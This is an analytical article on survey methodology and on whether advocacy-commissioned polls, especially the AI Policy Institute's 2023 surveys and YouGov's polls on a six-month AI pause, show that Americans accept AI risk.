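# Advocacy-commissioned opinion polls as evidence that the public accepts AI risk

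## What a commissioned poll can show about public acceptance

Polls on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular part of American politics in 2023. Newspapers, universities and polling firms ran many of them. Others came from groups that campaign for caution on AI, including the AI Policy Institute, founded that year. An advocacy-commissioned poll is one that such a group pays for and publishes, whoever does the interviewing. An independent survey house publishes polls that no campaigning client commissioned. YouGov does both kinds of work, so a poll with its name on it could be either.

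Most Americans polled that year agreed that AI threatened humanity, but when pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, almost nobody named AI. Both findings can be accurate, since a person can agree with a statement about extinction in a questionnaire and then not think about it for months. Whether the public had accepted that AI was dangerous depends on what a survey answer measures and on what acceptance means.

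Much of the polls' wording came from two public statements. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

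The letter's signatories wanted a specific and burdensome measure. The May sentence proposed no measure, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. A pollster who quotes the letter is therefore asking about a policy, while one who quotes the sentence is asking how one danger ranks among others. In either case, respondents who learn who signed can base their answers on the signatories as well as the wording.

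### How a poll is made

A client hires a polling firm and agrees a questionnaire with it. The firm then interviews respondents and weights their answers. Pollsters used to reach people mainly by dialling random telephone numbers, but many now use online panels, which are pools of people who have agreed to take surveys. Some firms recruit panel members at random, often from lists of postal addresses. Others let anyone sign up (an opt-in panel) and pick respondents who match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting corrects the remaining mismatch. If graduates make up half of the respondents but a third of all adults, each graduate's answer counts as two thirds of an answer and each non-graduate's as one and a third.

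A poll's margin of error covers only random sampling error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give some answer, the 95 percent margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a thousand respondents and an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. Weighting widens it. An opt-in panel is not a random sample, so the formula holds only if weighting has removed the differences between volunteers and everyone else. The formula also doesn't account for the wording of the question, and changes in wording can move answers by ten or twenty points.

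After the fieldwork, the results appear in toplines, which list the questions as worded with the percentage giving each answer, and usually in a press release that highlights a few of them. A client can influence the result in four ways without any dishonesty by the pollster. It can choose the wording, decide which questions to ask (for example, several on dangers and none on benefits), withhold answers it dislikes, and write the headline. A respected firm's name offers some assurance about the sample, but little about these four choices. An outsider can use published toplines to check the wording and the headline, but not to tell whether the client left a question out of them.

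Surveys by academics need checking too. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that contained public surveys on AI. Fourteen of the papers claimed representative samples, but they used "representative" inconsistently, and the 44 papers varied in how well they disclosed their methods.

### How questions change answers

Survey answers about visits to the doctor can be checked against medical records, but there is no such record for opinions, so researchers rely on split-ballot experiments, in which comparable groups answer different versions of a question. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) points out that these experiments can show that wording matters but usually cannot show which version is better. This limitation matters for polls about AI because *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler,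 Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that their results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

Some respondents have no opinion and make one up on the spot, and researchers call these answers "non-attitudes". The political scientist Philip Converse found signs of this in a survey that interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on policy correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5 from one interview to the next, though the overall percentages hardly moved. If people had been steadily changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about as well. Converse concluded that many people were picking answers more or less at random, out of politeness or to hide ignorance. Critics such as Christopher Achen blamed imprecise questions instead. Smith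 (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, took a middle position, arguing that invented answers are common but that no clear line separates them from weak opinions, or weak opinions from firm ones.

In the best-known demonstration, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that does not exist. In a sample from the Cincinnati area, according to Smith, 33 percent took a side. HuffPost describes another of the experiments, in which the share giving an opinion fell from 24 to 4 percent once respondents could say that they had not thought much about the issue. HuffPost and YouGov later repeated the question online with "unsure" as a visible option, and 15 percent still gave an opinion. When they attributed the idea to President Obama, 39 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats disagreed with it. When they attributed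 it to Republicans in Congress, 28 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans disagreed.

Some people answer questions about unfamiliar issues by guessing what the question is about and then drawing on a general leaning, rather than choosing at random. Smith describes this as imputation. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure measure on bank regulation, many respondents assumed from its name that it was meant to fight inflation and supported it for that reason. A question about an unfamiliar AI bill may well work the same way. The answer could sincerely express distrust of technology companies but reveal very little about what the respondent thinks of the bill.

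**Acquiescence** is some people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. To measure it, Schuman and Presser wrote two opposite statements about crime, one blaming individuals more than social conditions and the other the reverse. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6 percent agreed with the first, but only 43.2 percent disagreed with the second. The two figures would be equal if the form of the question made no difference.

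The effect has persisted beyond telephone interviews. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts asked 53 questions in six recent surveys in the United States and China, each in its original form and in reverse. The two forms gave different results on most questions, and the overestimates sometimes reached 40 or 50 points. They suggest that people may default to agreeing when a topic is new to them, as AI extinction probably was to many people polled about it in 2023. They propose asking both versions and correcting for the gap, on the assumption that acquiescence inflates agreement equally in each. Applied to the crime figures, this correction gives a midpoint of 51.4 percent instead of three in five.

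Polls often give respondents information or arguments before asking a question, and even one added clause can have the same effect as a long preamble. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 68 percent of Americans in January 2003 favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but 43 percent did when the question mentioned that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Earlier questions can also affect answers. In December 2008, 78 percent told Pew that they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88 percent did when asked right after a question about President Bush's performance.

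A preamble can be justified because people who know little about AI may need some facts to answer sensibly rather than guess. But the resulting figure then describes opinion after a briefing that the client wrote. An argument-pair question can reduce the briefing's influence by stating a case for and a case against, then asking which the respondent agrees with. Kalton and Schuman's review suggests that the second case has to be substantive, because adding "or oppose" to "do you favour" generally changes answers little, while adding a substantive alternative often changes them a great deal.

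A middle option is an answer between the two sides of a question, such as keeping AI development at its present pace. Offering one raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in Presser and Schuman's experiments and by 15 to 49 in a series by Kalton and colleagues. Presser and Schuman found that the middle option drew evenly from both sides, so the balance between them did not change. The balance did change in two of three comparable experiments by Kalton's group.

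Asking people first whether they have an opinion typically raises the share of don't-knows by 20 to 25 percentage points. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, the split among those who still answered stayed about the same. So the lack of a don't-know option tends to exaggerate the size of a majority more than it changes which side leads. For example, if a quarter of each side opts out, a lead of 60 to 40 becomes 45 to 30, and the leading side now has less than half of respondents. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, tested a don't-know filter and an agree-disagree format in 1974 and again in 1982, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the results generally held.

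Question format is the factor most relevant to the puzzle of 2023. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of options, 58 percent chose it, but only 35 percent named it when they had to come up with an answer themselves. The open-ended version comes closer to measuring salience, the weight people give an issue when nobody prompts them. Asking people to rate an issue's importance is no substitute. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 65 percent of those who called a balanced federal budget very important knew that the budget was in deficit, compared with 85 percent of those who called it unimportant. Smith suspects that some people with little interest in budgets answered "important" because it seemed the proper thing to say.

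Kalton and Schuman note that experienced analysts are wary of overall percentages for all these reasons. These analysts prefer to compare groups, or answers to the same question over time, hoping that the wording distorts both sides of the comparison equally, as it usually does. Headlines about AI polls, however, almost always report the overall percentage.

### Push polls and loaded questions

Journalists often call a survey with slanted questions a push poll, but the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) reserves the term for political telemarketing that poses as research. The callers want to change votes. They may phone many thousands of people, without a random sample, and ask one or a few hostile questions about a single candidate or issue. In Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017), the pollster Mark Mellman said his profession had long agreed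 on what the term covers. The political consultants' association condemned the practice in 1995.

A message test is a legitimate survey that measures which arguments persuade respondents. It may contain harsh claims about one side, but it uses a random sample, typically of 400 to 1,500 people, and asks more than a few questions. The interviewer often does not name the client. AAPOR accepts this because the name could bias the answers, but that does not justify hiding the client after the results are published.

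By this definition, a poll of a thousand people with published toplines is not a push poll, however slanted its wording. Some such polls can fairly be criticized for asking push questions, which are loaded with one side's claims to produce a wanted answer. Even when the fieldwork is good, a client can misrepresent a message test by publishing the figure obtained after respondents heard the arguments as what the public thinks.

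### What counts as acceptance

The idea that a claim of danger needs somebody's acceptance comes from securitization theory in international relations, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. In a "securitizing move", an actor declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a state or the environment, and demands measures beyond ordinary politics. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. Governments need not have adopted an emergency measure, but the claim must have won enough support to make such a measure defensible.

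The three authors said little about who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it had accepted anything. Thierry Balzacq addressed this gap in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005). He treated securitization as persuasion, whose success depends on the audience's state of mind, the circumstances and the speaker's standing. He also distinguished moral support, which the wider public can give, from the formal support of a body with the power to decide.

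In *Actor, Audience(s) and Emergency Measures* (2008), Paul Roe applied the distinction between moral and formal support to Britain's part in the invasion of Iraq. Much of the public withheld moral support from the Blair government, but the House of Commons gave formal support by 412 votes to 149. Roe added that an audience may agree that a threat exists and still reject the proposed response. Someone who agrees with the May 2023 sentence therefore accepts that there is a threat, but has not agreed to a measure, as someone who agrees with the March 2023 letter has.

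A poll can therefore be evidence of moral support for the threat, the measure or both, but it cannot establish formal support, which has to be judged from votes, laws and executive decisions. Unlike the government in Roe's case, the AI campaigners of 2023 held no office and had to persuade those who did. Publishing a poll was part of that effort, in effect a way to tell officials that the public had already been won over. The campaigners therefore had a stake in the same number that an outsider would use to judge their success.

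### The charge that polls create opinion

Some sociologists reject the premise that a poll measures an existing public opinion. Herbert Blumer argued in 1948 that public opinion acts through organised groups with very unequal influence, such as unions, businesses and churches, and that officials respond to pressure from those groups. In his view, a pollster who adds up isolated individuals and gives each the same weight is counting something that plays no part in politics. Pierre Bourdieu went further in a 1972 lecture titled *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*. He objected to three assumptions behind polling: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions deserve asking. The definition of public opinion remains in dispute, and *The Psychology of Public Opinion* lists several versions, including the sum of individual opinions,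 the majority view and a general consensus.

Bourdieu's third point is a problem for the AI polls. Few Americans were demanding a vote on a six-month pause when pollsters began asking about it. Campaigners had raised the question, and they could cite the majority in each new poll.

Converse replied to both sociologists in 1987. He argued that politicians themselves had generally come to understand public opinion as the tally of individuals that the sociologists disparaged, and that a number officials take seriously plays a part in politics whatever its origins. The experiments on question wording suggest a further reply, which is that an answer produced only by one questionnaire should shift or vanish in the next. A majority that appears in different wordings, from different firms, over several years probably reflects some real disposition, as even the guesses about the Monetary Control Act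 did.

That answers Blumer's objection better than Bourdieu's. A person can give the same answer for years to a question she would never have raised, and it would be a stretch to call her answer a demand. Whether opinions are stable and whether people consider the issue important therefore need separate evidence.

### Four questions for each poll

1. **Does the result survive rewording?** A majority that holds when the statement is turned round, or when respondents can choose a middle option or admit to having no opinion, is stronger evidence than a larger majority from a single favourable question.
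2. **Do pollsters without a stake find it?** Agreement between an advocacy-commissioned poll and an independent survey house makes it unlikely that the client produced the result. Both may still have used the same weak question, so the comparison has to go down to the wording.
3. **Do people give the issue weight unprompted?** Answers in people's own words come closest to this. Dreksler and colleagues caution that what people think about something does not translate directly into how they act, so conduct, such as how people vote, is worth having as well.
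4. **Did those who decide act on it?** Legislators may share the public's worry and do nothing, or pass a law for reasons of their own. A law that follows a poll is evidence of formal support, and it takes more than the order of events to show that the poll had anything to do with it.

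## The AI Policy Institute's first polls, July to December 2023

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) announced its launch on 9 August 2023 in a press release that also reported a poll of 1,001 American voters, most of whom were worried about AI. It ran further surveys in September, October and December. All of these were advocacy-commissioned polls, and AIPI was largely open about what it wanted from them.

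### The institute and its purpose

Daniel Colson, AIPI's founder and executive director, had earlier co-founded Reserve, a company offering financial services in countries with high inflation, and had done research on military strategy and catastrophic risk. AIPI explained its purpose in its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It wrote that most people working on AI either had a vested interest in advancing it or were academics, and that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and to recommend legislation. It described its core mission as demonstrating that the public had valid concerns and wanted regulation, and said it would channel those feelings and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also conceded that AI was less salient than other political issues because its effects had so far been only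 moderate.

Records of who paid for the polls are patchy for 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), through which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn makes many grants, published most of its awards for the second half of that year, and AIPI is not among them. For 2024, Longterm Wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute* lists $142,000 from Tallinn through the same fund. AIPI's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, a fundraising appeal for its 2026 budget, reports about $2.3 million in charitable income over twelve months from the fund and individual donors, including $1.635 million from two of the fund's grants. AIPI planned to spend about a quarter of a $3.87 million budget on polling, research and events, and it described the polling as a way to show elected officials what voters prefer.

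An organisation whose mission is to demonstrate that the public is worried has a fair idea of what it hopes to find. Its questionnaires therefore deserve a close reading, though its results aren't necessarily false. The figures don't measure what people thought beforehand if the "shaping" happened in the questions, by pushing respondents towards an answer, but they are sound if AIPI asked fair questions and only then used the results to influence others, however hard it campaigned. AIPI's statement of purpose is consistent with either case. An advocate that needs lawmakers to believe its numbers also has some incentive to make them accurate, since a hostile lobby can commission its own poll.

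### Fieldwork and question-writing

YouGov interviewed the 1,001 voters online, in English, from 18 to 21 July 2023. According to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), the weights covered gender, age, race, education and region. AIPI gave the margin of error as 3.3 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points, so the sample seems to have needed fairly little weighting. Nothing in this design biases the answers in AIPI's favour.

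AIPI said that it had commissioned the July survey and that YouGov had conducted it, which leaves open who wrote the questions. A note at the end of AIPI's next release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, shows that AIPI chose the wording of at least one question in the September poll. To open-source a model usually means to publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run or modify it. AIPI explained that most respondents probably would not know the term, "so we chose to simplify the question slightly". AIPI very likely chose the wording in July too, since it described the division of labour in the same terms for both polls.

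AIPI linked to the toplines in its releases. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts kept updating until January 2024, summarises those toplines question by question and labels AIPI "a pro-caution advocacy organization". AI Impacts had no obvious wish to embarrass the institute, since it belonged to the same funding circles. The 2023 grant round that did not list AIPI recommended $162,000 for AI Impacts from the Future of Life Institute and $179,000 from Tallinn.

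AIPI's poll asked respondents to rate their concern about seven risks from AI, but AI Impacts' summary records no matching list of benefits. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll published the same month listed five risks and five benefits. After reading about both, 54 percent of its respondents were fearful and 46 percent optimistic. In AIPI's poll, 62 percent of voters were concerned, 21 percent excited and 16 percent neutral. The polls differed in other ways, including the neutral option, so the list of benefits may account for only part of the gap. Still, AIPI's figures alone make the country look less divided than the Harris poll suggests.

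The toplines also include results that did not suit AIPI especially well. The institute wanted to draw attention away from everyday harms and towards catastrophe, yet the most common concern, shared by 81 percent of respondents, was that someone would use AI to hack their personal data. AIPI published that figure in the toplines but left it out of its list of main findings. A legally enforced pause on advanced research had 49 percent support, just short of a majority.

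### From answer scale to headline

At its launch, the institute reported that 86 percent of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and that 76 percent believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A breakdown by AI Impacts shows that each figure combines three answers.

| What respondents rated | Extremely | Very | Somewhat | Not at all | Headline |
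|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely it is that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 28% | 25% | 33% | 7% | 86% |
| How concerned they are about a threat to the existence of the human race | 24% | 19% | 33% | 18% | 76% |

In both cases the largest group chose "somewhat". If AIPI had counted only the two stronger answers, the headline figures would have been 53 percent for a catastrophe, still a majority, and 43 percent for a threat to human existence.

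Counting "somewhat" is defensible, because a person who finds a catastrophe somewhat likely has not dismissed it. The scale is more of a problem because it offered three degrees of yes and one flat no, so respondents with mild doubts had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". Two months earlier, a Fox News telephone poll had used a balanced scale to ask voters how concerned they were about AI in general. It found that 25 percent were extremely concerned, 31 percent very concerned, 34 percent "not very" concerned and 8 percent not at all concerned. The "not very" group is about as large as AIPI's "somewhat" group. The polls asked different questions, so the two groups can't be treated as the same people, but many of AIPI's "somewhat" respondents would plausibly have chosen an answer on the unworried side of Fox's scale.

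The word "could" also weakens the catastrophe question, because rating how likely it is that AI *could* cause something is close to rating whether the thing is possible. As summarised, the question gave no date and no definition of a catastrophic event, so one person may have pictured a power cut and another the end of civilisation. The 7 percent who answered "not at all" were ruling out a wide range of events, and the 86 percent may share little beyond being unwilling to do that.

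On the other item, respondents said how *concerned* they were about a threat to human existence, but AIPI's press release presented their answers as what they *believed*. People can be somewhat concerned about an event they think very improbable, as many airline passengers are about a crash. Concern about hacked data, at 81 percent, was also only five points higher than concern about extinction. When three quarters of respondents or more are worried about nearly every listed danger, the percentages are weak evidence of how seriously they take any one of them.

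The launch release also gives two figures for the catastrophe item, 83 percent in the summary at the top and 86 percent in the list of findings. The answers in the toplines add up to 86. Rounding could shift the sum of three percentages by only about a point, so the 83 is probably a mistake or left over from a draft. AIPI's figure for slowing AI development, 72 percent to 8, seems to combine the first number from one question (72 to 12) with the second from another (82 to 8). These errors suggest that nobody checked the release carefully against the toplines, though neither changes which side was ahead, and one made the danger look smaller.

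AIPI asked voters whether they agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 82 percent agreed while 13 percent disagreed. One-sided statements like this encourage respondents to agree. Yet a month earlier Ipsos, an independent polling firm, had found that 83 percent did not trust the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly, while 15 percent did. AIPI's slanted wording seems to have hurt its credibility without distorting this particular result.

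### Questions that came with arguments

In much of the July questionnaire, respondents read brief arguments before giving their view. After reading such arguments, 65 percent supported requiring developers to show that advanced models are safe before release, and 11 percent opposed it. Requiring proof of origin in AI-generated images had 76 percent support and 9 percent opposition. AIPI announced these results on 11 August in a second release drawn from the same interviews. The release did not mention that respondents had read arguments first, so a reader would have taken the figures for opinions people already held.

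One policy item asked about a package of licences for organisations producing advanced models, safety evaluations of the models and audits by independent experts. The package was supported by 64 percent and opposed by 13 percent. Someone who liked audits but disliked licences could only accept or refuse the whole package. A lawmaker drafting a bill could learn from this result that the package was popular, but not which of its measures were.

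Even some people who shared AIPI's worries criticised the poll. On an online forum, one reader complained that many of the long questions, some of them several paragraphs, were phrased to favour caution. The reader added that plenty of short questions were free of this slant and drew answers that leaned the same way, and doubted that any rewording could reverse such lopsided results. Another participant thought opinion could still shift, since people often oppose a technology when it is new and warm to it later.

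The toplines support both the complaint about the poll and the defence of it. On slowing AI, the cautious answer led by 82 to 8 when the question included arguments and by 72 to 12 in a short version. The two versions also offered different answer options, so the arguments may not explain the whole difference. The most balanced short question asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about the growth of AI, with two degrees of each and "totally neutral" in between. It has no obvious slant, and concern led by 62 to 21.

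AIPI also published results on that question that were less useful to its cause. When AIPI (2025) asked it again in January 2025, 25 percent were excited and 25 percent neutral, leaving at most about half concerned. Because the sample and weighting had changed, the drop from 62 percent may overstate any real change in mood.

#### Open-source models and caution

The September poll is more useful for examining argument-pair questions, because AIPI based its headlines on them. YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. After reading brief arguments, 23 percent said that "we should open source powerful AI models" and 47 percent said that we should not. AIPI reported this as opposition by two to one. The ratio is accurate, but opponents were less than half of respondents, and 30 percent took neither side.

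It makes sense that so many respondents were undecided, since few voters had heard of the subject. The simplified wording helps respondents, but it also changes what they are judging. "Powerful AI models" sounds more ominous than "model weights", and people who have never heard of open-source software may well think they are being asked whether dangerous machines should be handed out freely. Like the people who guessed at the purpose of the Monetary Control Act, these respondents were probably expressing a real leaning, but it was about powerful technology in the wrong hands and cannot settle how a law should treat published weights.

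By AIPI's account of the question, 71 percent of respondents chose the view that AI's possible dangers outweigh its possible benefits and that people should therefore "err on the side of caution", while 29 percent chose the view that "too much caution" would reduce the chances of reaping those benefits.

The two positions are not evenly worded. "Err on the side of caution" is familiar good advice, whereas "too much" of anything is bad by definition, so the second position sounds like a quibble. The first position also combines two claims. A voter might expect AI to do more good than harm and still want to go carefully, as most people do with new medicines. That voter would presumably have picked caution, and AIPI would then have counted her under its headline that voters say AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The question did give the other side a real argument, the loss of benefits, instead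 of a bare "or disagree".

The two shares add up to 100 percent, which suggests that respondents had no way to decline. If 30 percent had declined, as many as took no side on open-sourcing, and both camps had shrunk in proportion to their size, the result would have been about 50 to 20. Caution would still have won easily, but with half of respondents instead of 71 percent. In April, Ipsos had found a similar split, with 75 percent calling "unchecked development of AI" the bigger risk and 21 percent choosing government regulation that slows development. But "unchecked" is no more neutral than AIPI's phrasing, so the agreement between the two polls is weaker support than it first appears.

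On another September question, voters thought by 68 percent to 31 that companies calling for strict safety controls on AI were trying to do what was best for the public rather than acting out of self-interest. That fits awkwardly with the July results, in which 82 percent agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves. A person can hold both views, since a company that asks for outside control is not asking to regulate itself. But it is just as likely that many respondents reacted to agreeable words such as "strict safety controls" and had no settled view of the companies.

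#### The EU AI Act

In December, AIPI polled Americans on the European Union's AI Act, which EU negotiators had just agreed on. The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers of risk and sets testing requirements for the large general-purpose models known as foundation models. AIPI's *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reported that 48 percent supported passing the Act and 13 percent opposed it "after learning about" the tiers and the testing.

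Few American voters could have said anything about the Act without such a preamble, so the result measures how people hearing of the law for the first time reacted to AIPI's short description. Even with that description, 39 percent took no side, which AIPI's summary of "nearly a 4:1 margin" leaves out.

A larger share, 64 percent, wanted similar rules in the United States. Respondents may have felt freer to judge their own country's laws than Europe's. AIPI also described the American version as putting safety ahead of speed, which probably raised support. On a companion item, 73 percent agreed that the United States is a leader in technology and should therefore lead in setting the rules. This is close to a push question, because respondents could not reject the policy without also rejecting praise for their country.

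The December fieldwork also deserves less confidence than July's. AIPI named no survey firm in the release, and it described its 1,222 respondents as adults in one sentence and as voters in others. All the interviews took place on a single day. The stated margin of error was 4.2 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 540 people would give, so the weighting probably had to adjust the sample much more than it had in YouGov's poll. Such loose descriptions became usual in AIPI's later polls. In the heading of *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, AIPI wrote only that the survey went out "over web panels", although it added that it weighted respondents by whether they had passed attention checks. Readers of these later polls have to trust AIPI for the sample as well as for the questions.

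### How news outlets reported the polls

AIPI gave the July results to Axios as an exclusive. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) opened by calling AIPI a "new AI-focused think tank" and mentioned only near the end, while introducing a quotation from Colson, that it "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment". The article did not mention that AIPI meant to put pressure on lawmakers, although AIPI had said so in its release. It did cite other surveys, including an international KPMG study that found 71 percent in favour of regulation across 17 countries.

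Other outlets left out AIPI's aim of shaping public opinion. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* described AIPI as a think tank "aimed at measuring public opinion on AI" and providing policy expertise. The article was otherwise careful, stating that AIPI had commissioned the poll and reporting that 30 percent were unsure whether a federal agency should regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* called AIPI an "AI-focused think tank" and described the agreement between the parties as especially notable. It reported 82 percent to 8 for slowing AI, figures that appear in the poll's toplines, unlike those in AIPI's own release.

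None of the three broke down the 86 percent or mentioned that a third of all respondents had said only "somewhat". A reporter would have had to open the toplines to find that out, and the release already supplied a sentence they could use as written.

Small distortions appeared as other outlets repeated the figures. Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* (2023) reported that 18 percent trusted technology leaders to control AI, evidently by subtracting from 100 the 82 percent who said they did not. In fact, 13 percent had disagreed with that statement and the rest had given no view. Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reprinted the release almost word for word, including the stray 83 percent and AIPI's stated intention to "advocate", which is in the full title. Some months later, PC Gamer's *63% of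 surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* described the 63 percent result on another item in the September poll as "definitely unanimous".

The sponsor's name could drop out when campaigners cited the poll. PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, lists the July results on its page *Polls and surveys*, including the 83 percent figure and the mismatched 72 to 8, and attributes them to "US citizens, YouGov". A reader would naturally take this for one of YouGov's own polls, but YouGov did the interviewing for a campaigning client, the AI Policy Institute, which supplied the questions.

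## Polls on pausing or slowing AI development

In 2023 pollsters asked Americans whether AI development should stop for six months and whether it should slow down in general. Support ranged from 49 to 69 percent for a pause and from 33 to 82 percent for slowing down, depending on the question. AIPI, an advocacy group, published the highest figure for slowing down, as might be expected, but also the lowest for a pause. YouGov found 69 percent support for a pause in a poll that had no client. The client's sympathies therefore can't explain the whole spread, and much of it comes from the answer options respondents were given.

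### YouGov's test of its own wording

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity.'" It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Support was 69 percent (41 percent strongly, 28 percent somewhat) and opposition was 13 percent (4 percent strongly, 9 percent somewhat), with 18 percent unsure.

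The preamble mentioned the signatories and their fears but nobody who disagreed with them. After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April and randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The first asked only about the pause and didn't mention the letter. The second repeated the original preamble word for word. The third added to that preamble that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had large social and economic benefits.

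| Version | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Neither | Margin on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poll, letter cited | 20,810 | 69% | 13% | 18% | ±0.6 |
| Second poll, letter cited | about 333 | 61% | 19% | 20% | ±5.2 |
| Second poll, letter and critics cited | about 333 | 60% | 20% | 20% | ±5.3 |
| Second poll, plain | about 333 | 57% | 22% | 21% | ±5.3 |

The margins in the table assume that YouGov divided the 1,000 people evenly and that each group was a simple random sample.

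Support was 12 points higher in the first row than in the last, but 8 of those points cannot be an effect of the one-sided preamble, because support fell by that much between the two polls among people who read exactly the same words. The other 4 points are the gap between the original preamble and the plain question within the second poll, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The combined margin of error for the gap between the original and plain versions is about 7.5 points, or about 9 if weighting widened the margins as much as it did in YouGov's June poll. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested", which fairly describes the figures. The preamble can't have created the majority, since there was also a majority on the plain question, but the test was too small to rule out an effect of six or seven points.

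The critics' objection lowered support by one point. Perhaps respondents didn't care about the arguments either way. The added sentence also did little to balance the question, because it cited unnamed critics against more than a thousand technology leaders.

The 8-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, since its margin of error is only about 6 points, even allowing for weighting. But YouGov changed more than the wording between the two polls. It surveyed citizens instead of all adults, which probably made little difference because the two groups overlap heavily. It also changed the question order. In the first poll, the pause question followed one on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In the second, respondents had already considered nine ways humanity might end, including AI. This could have raised support for a pause, or lowered it by making AI seem like one worry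 among many. YouGov also ran the first poll on a single day, when the letter was still fresh news.

The results don't show which of these explanations is correct. They do show that a very large sample does little to make a single poll reliable. The first poll had 20,810 respondents and a margin of error of less than one point, but YouGov's own repeat within about a week came out 8 points lower.

### Later questions about a pause

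Later in April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested whether a more neutral question would produce the same result as YouGov's. It recruited people through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and kept 2,444 adults who passed its attention checks. It then used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each demographic group and weighted those estimates by each group's share of the population.

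Rethink Priorities' question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". Rethink Priorities worded it this way to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the questioner wants. It estimated that 51 percent of adults would support a pause, 25 percent would oppose it, 20 percent would be neutral and 4 percent would say they didn't know.

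Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the lower support. It also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov had not, but this is probably not the main reason. 24 percent took no side, compared with 20 percent in YouGov's version with the critics, so the neutral answer seems mostly to have replaced "not sure". It also can't explain why opposition was 5 points higher.

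The wording is a better explanation, because "other technology leaders" have the same standing as the signatories. The sample may also have contributed, since people who take online surveys for a research pool are probably more familiar with AI tools than average. In the second April poll, YouGov found that frequent users of such tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, but also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure.

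Support for a pause exceeded opposition in every group Rethink Priorities examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose one, and the oldest respondents were the most supportive. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed, although Democrats more strongly favored having a federal agency regulate AI. Rethink Priorities thought that people might have pictured companies pausing voluntarily. If so, the agreement between the parties could depend on the question not specifying who would enforce the pause.

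In July, AIPI asked voters about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and according to AI Impacts, 49 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. Unlike Rethink Priorities' question, AIPI's specified legal enforcement and had no six-month limit, but the result was nearly the same. This is some evidence that support for a pause did not depend on people assuming it would be voluntary. Although AIPI could have used the result, it left the pause out of the list of findings in its launch release, presumably because 49 percent would make a poor headline.

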